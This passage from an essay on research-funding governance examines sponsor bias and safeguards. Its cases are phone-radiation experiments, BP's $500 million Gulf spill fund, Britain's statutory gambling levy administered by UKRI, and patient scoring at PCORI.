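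| Source of funding | Experiments | With at least one significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Phone industry only | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Public agencies or charities | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Mixed, including industry | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Not reported | 22 | 17 (77%) |

The odds of finding an effect were 4 to 8 for the experiments that industry alone paid for and 9 to 2 for the public ones. The odds ratio is 0.11, so the industry odds were about one-ninth of the public odds. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few experiments (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.78). Adjusting for the quality of the experiments and the number of outcomes they reported did not change the result much.

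A team that measures many outcomes will probably find an effect in at least one by chance. If phones had no effect and a team tested 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰). The industry's experiments reported the most outcomes, so chance alone should have given them more significant effects than the others, not fewer.

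Huss and colleagues found that results differed by sponsor, but they could not tell which group's results were closer to the truth. A significant effect was not necessarily harmful, and could be a slight change in brain activity during sleep. Journals also tend to prefer studies that find an effect, as Greenbaum told Congress in 2012, so some publicly funded experiments that found none may have gone unpublished. If phones had no effect, the industry's experiments would have been more accurate.

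The mixed group is the most relevant to the British programme, and its results were much closer to those of the publicly funded experiments. This is encouraging, but Huss and colleagues sorted experiments by who paid, not by whether an independent committee had chosen the project. The review also covered short laboratory experiments, so it is little help in judging studies of cancer.

### BP's $500 million

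In May 2010, while oil was still leaking from its Macondo well into the Gulf of Mexico, BP promised $500 million over ten years for research on the spill. It gave some early money directly to research institutions in the region. The White House then asked BP to consult the governors of the Gulf states, and in March 2011 the company signed an agreement with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five states.

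BP and the alliance each appointed half of a 20-member board. This was a larger share than Novartis had at Berkeley, but BP's appointees were scientists from outside the company. Rita Colwell, a former director of the US National Science Foundation, chaired the board. The agreement set five broad themes, including how the oil spread and how it affected ecosystems and human health. The board held open competitions within those themes, with outside reviewers. BP had no right to approve papers, and researchers had to make their data public.

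Setting up these rules delayed the research. The board announced its first large awards, worth $112.5 million, in August 2011, more than a year after engineers capped the well. By then much of the oil had dispersed, and researchers who had not already collected samples could no longer do so. A permanent body with reserves, like the Health Effects Institute, could have started sooner.

BP's money paid for findings the company had reason to dislike. During the spill, responders used about seven million litres of chemical dispersants, which break oil into small droplets, partly in the hope that microbes would consume it faster. Sara Kleindienst and colleagues (2015), who had funding from the initiative, reported in *PNAS* that a dispersant suppressed some of the microbes that degrade oil. BP could not stop its fund from supporting this work. Other scientists have reported the opposite result,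 so the question is not settled.

The initiative's main advantage was probably that BP had committed the whole sum at the start. The board never had to ask the company for a renewal, so it had no financial reason to avoid annoying BP. The money ended after ten years, and researchers whose laboratories had focused on the spill had to find other funding.

### Britain's levy on gambling

Gambling companies in Britain used to decide for themselves how much to donate to charities such as GambleAware, where researchers applied for grants. The companies did not formally choose projects, but critics thought the results still suited them.

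Critics complained mainly about which questions were studied. Will Prochaska, director of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, told Times Higher Education (*Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*, 2025) that the industry was comfortable with research on what was wrong with individual gamblers, but less comfortable with research on its advertising and products. Bero's evidence to the National Academies supports this. She said industry-funded gambling research tends to emphasise psychological or genetic traits, much as the tobacco industry once looked for a genetic explanation of addiction to smoking.

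The old system also kept people out of the field. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University who studies online gambling, said he had talented colleagues who would never work on the subject because they feared for their reputations.

In April 2025 the government replaced the donations with a compulsory levy, so a company can no longer reduce its contribution because it dislikes a study. The government expected the levy to raise between £90 million and £100 million a year. According to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd December 2025* (2025), a fifth of the money goes to research, mostly through UKRI. The rest pays for prevention and treatment.

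UKRI's first calls nevertheless caused a dispute. In June 2025 it invited bids for a £10 million research centre. The call listed partnerships with organisations outside universities as essential and included "industry" among the possible partners. Prochaska said the themes and the original policy on conflicts of interest "could have been written by the gambling industry". UKRI replied that it had never required anyone to work with gambling companies and that "industry" meant businesses in general. It updated the call seven times in less than two months.

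The rules are now stricter. Under UKRI's call for the centre, companies that pay the levy cannot host awards or receive any of the research money. In a 2026 call, UKRI tells applicants who want to involve the industry to discuss it with the funder before they apply. These rules sensibly leave room for a researcher who needs betting records that only a company holds, but that researcher will still depend on the company's cooperation.

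Some academics wanted UKRI to bar, for at least three years, anyone who had recently received GambleAware funding. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, said a five-year delay was generally good practice for people who had taken an industry's money. McAlaney answered that a ban would exclude nearly every established gambling researcher in Britain. UKRI chose to manage conflicts case by case. This approach keeps experienced people in the field, but if reviewers reward publication records built on industry donations, independent money could reinforce the old research agenda, as it did in Holman and Bruner's simulations.

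Officials who distribute the prevention money required charities to review any materials and methods they had adopted while taking money from the industry or GambleAware, according to *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding*. A funder could similarly ask researchers, for example, to explain why they still use a questionnaire or a definition of harm from that period.

### What the levy has paid for

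By August 2026, UKRI listed one national research centre, 19 partnerships, 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence and five fellowships. Heather Wardle of the University of Glasgow leads the centre, with partners at King's College London, Sheffield and Swansea (University of Glasgow's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*).

The titles suggest a broader agenda than critics feared. Teams are reviewing restrictions on gambling advertising, sponsorship in sport and the commercial causes of harm. A partnership at Stirling will study how local licensing could reduce harm, and researchers in another will help develop and evaluate an education programme that challenges the industry's "gamble responsibly" message (London South Bank University's *New funding for gambling harm programme built on lived experience and evidence* (2026)). UKRI also funded a lot of work on individuals,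 including reviews of sleep, neurodivergence and menstrual change. These may be good subjects, since a treatment service needs to know who is at risk.

Titles alone cannot show that the levy changed the agenda. Someone would have to sort GambleAware's old grants and UKRI's new ones by the same rules, then check how many of the people studying advertising had wanted to study it earlier but could not get funding. That would be a fairly good test because the source of the money changed on a known date while many of the researchers stayed the same.

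The University of St Andrews received £150,000 for one year to prepare a bid for a four-year, £5 million project, according to the university's *Funding awarded for new national research programme on gambling harms*. If the other partnerships have to compete for similar sums, the choice among them will show more about UKRI's priorities than the first round does.

The levy also gives more influence to public bodies with interests of their own. UKRI works with the government and the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, and has placed research fellows in both, which should help officials use the findings. But a study of whether the regulator acted too slowly would be awkward for the Commission, which is a partner in the programme. The Treasury also collects gambling taxes, so the government has a financial stake in the industry it is asking researchers to examine.

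### Giving patients a score

Even when companies are kept out of the selection, the people affected by a product or policy may still have no say in it. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which the US Congress created in 2010 to fund comparisons of medical treatments, gave some of them a vote. Its reviewers include scientists, patients and "stakeholders" such as doctors, carers and people from health organisations.

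Rachael Fleurence and colleagues (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2014) examined the institute's first round of reviews. In the first phase, 363 scientists scored 480 applications. In the second phase, 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 stakeholders scored the applications that had advanced, met to discuss them, and then scored them again. Of the 25 applications with the best final scores, only 13 had ranked in the top 25 when scientists alone scored them.

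Twelve of the 25 places therefore changed, but Fleurence and colleagues could not attribute all the changes to the patients. The second phase also involved different scientists and a face-to-face discussion, and either could have altered the ranking. Having a second panel of scientists, without patients, review the same applications would have separated these effects.

The three groups' scores agreed little before the meeting and much more afterwards, but the scores don't show why. Perhaps each group learned from the others, with a patient explaining that a trial's schedule of hospital visits was unrealistic and a statistician explaining why the trial needed a control group. Patients may also have deferred to the scientists.

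A different ranking is not necessarily better. To find out, the institute would need to follow the funded projects and check whether those the patients favoured recruited more people or changed more treatment decisions. This comparison would still leave out the rejected applications.

A funder that reserves seats for "stakeholders" may admit operators alongside the people affected by them, because the category can include insurers and drug companies. Some patient organisations also take money from drug companies. For research on border surveillance, a refugee organisation with a seat would contribute knowledge that a border guard does not have, but calling both of them "users" of the research would hide the difference in their interests.

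The Health Effects Institute is more cautious. Its advisory council on community health includes local campaigners, while a separate committee of scientists oversees the research. The campaigners can raise a question, such as the effect of lorries on a neighbourhood near a warehouse, but they do not score proposals. This protects technical judgement, but the campaigners' priorities could disappear once the research begins, as happened to the patient groups Gläser and Laudel described.

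### Which safeguards have faced a comparison

The evidence is strongest for keeping sponsors out of the choice of individual projects. It comes from a comparison of the projects chosen by executives and by scientists at the tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research. The phone experiments give weaker support, because those with mixed funding had results closer to those of publicly funded experiments than to those of experiments funded by industry alone.

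The Air Force study supports leaving the topic open, at least for contracts and patents. A before-and-after comparison suggests that patient reviewers change the ranking, but it cannot show whether they improve it. Disclosure does less than its popularity suggests. Bero said that it makes bias easier to study but does not eliminate it.

The only evidence for other features is that the programmes with them have gone well. The Health Effects Institute's second committee seems well designed, and the Six Cities reanalysis went as the institute's founders would have hoped, but there is no similar institute without such a committee to compare it with. There is no such comparison for BP's jointly appointed board either. Both programmes attracted unusual public attention, which may have restrained their sponsors as much as the rules did. Britain's levy has hardly any record yet.

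Funders could test some of these features cheaply. For instance, UKRI could send the same gambling proposals to two panels, only one of which includes people who have experienced gambling harm, and publish how the rankings differed. It could also hide applicants' publication records from one group of reviewers to see whether researchers from the GambleAware years lost their advantage.

### Where the arrangements are weakest

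Sponsors keep some power as long as they can decline to renew their funding. BP's ten-year commitment largely removed this problem. A compulsory levy removes it for individual companies, though Parliament could still change the rate or ministers spend the money differently. Intermediaries can also close, as the AI Safety Fund's first manager did. An endowment would give more protection than a five-year grant, but sponsors would have to give up much more money at once.

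A narrow remit is harder to notice than misconduct, because it can leave questions unstudied even when everyone in the programme behaves well. The Health Effects Institute's 2010 review established that traffic fumes worsen children's asthma, but the institute takes no position on what governments should do about it. Greenbaum defended this rule, arguing that people might otherwise read later studies as support for a position the institute had already taken. BP's fund paid for research on the consequences of the spill and left the company's conduct before the explosion to official investigators. After the 1974 split, the US nuclear regulator could pay for safety research itself. Where no public body can do that, questions outside an industry-funded remit may have no funder.

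The choice of board members matters most where the sponsors must approve them. Either sponsor of the Health Effects Institute can keep out a person it strongly dislikes, which helps both sponsors trust the board but probably favours people who have criticised neither. Greenbaum warned Congress against the opposite mistake, excluding good scientists merely because a company or the EPA had once funded them. One compromise is to let a scientific academy nominate the members and allow each sponsor to object only to a specific conflict of interest, with its reasons on the public record. Under that rule, the NFL would have had to explain publicly, before any competition began, why a critic of football should not help choose research on head injuries.
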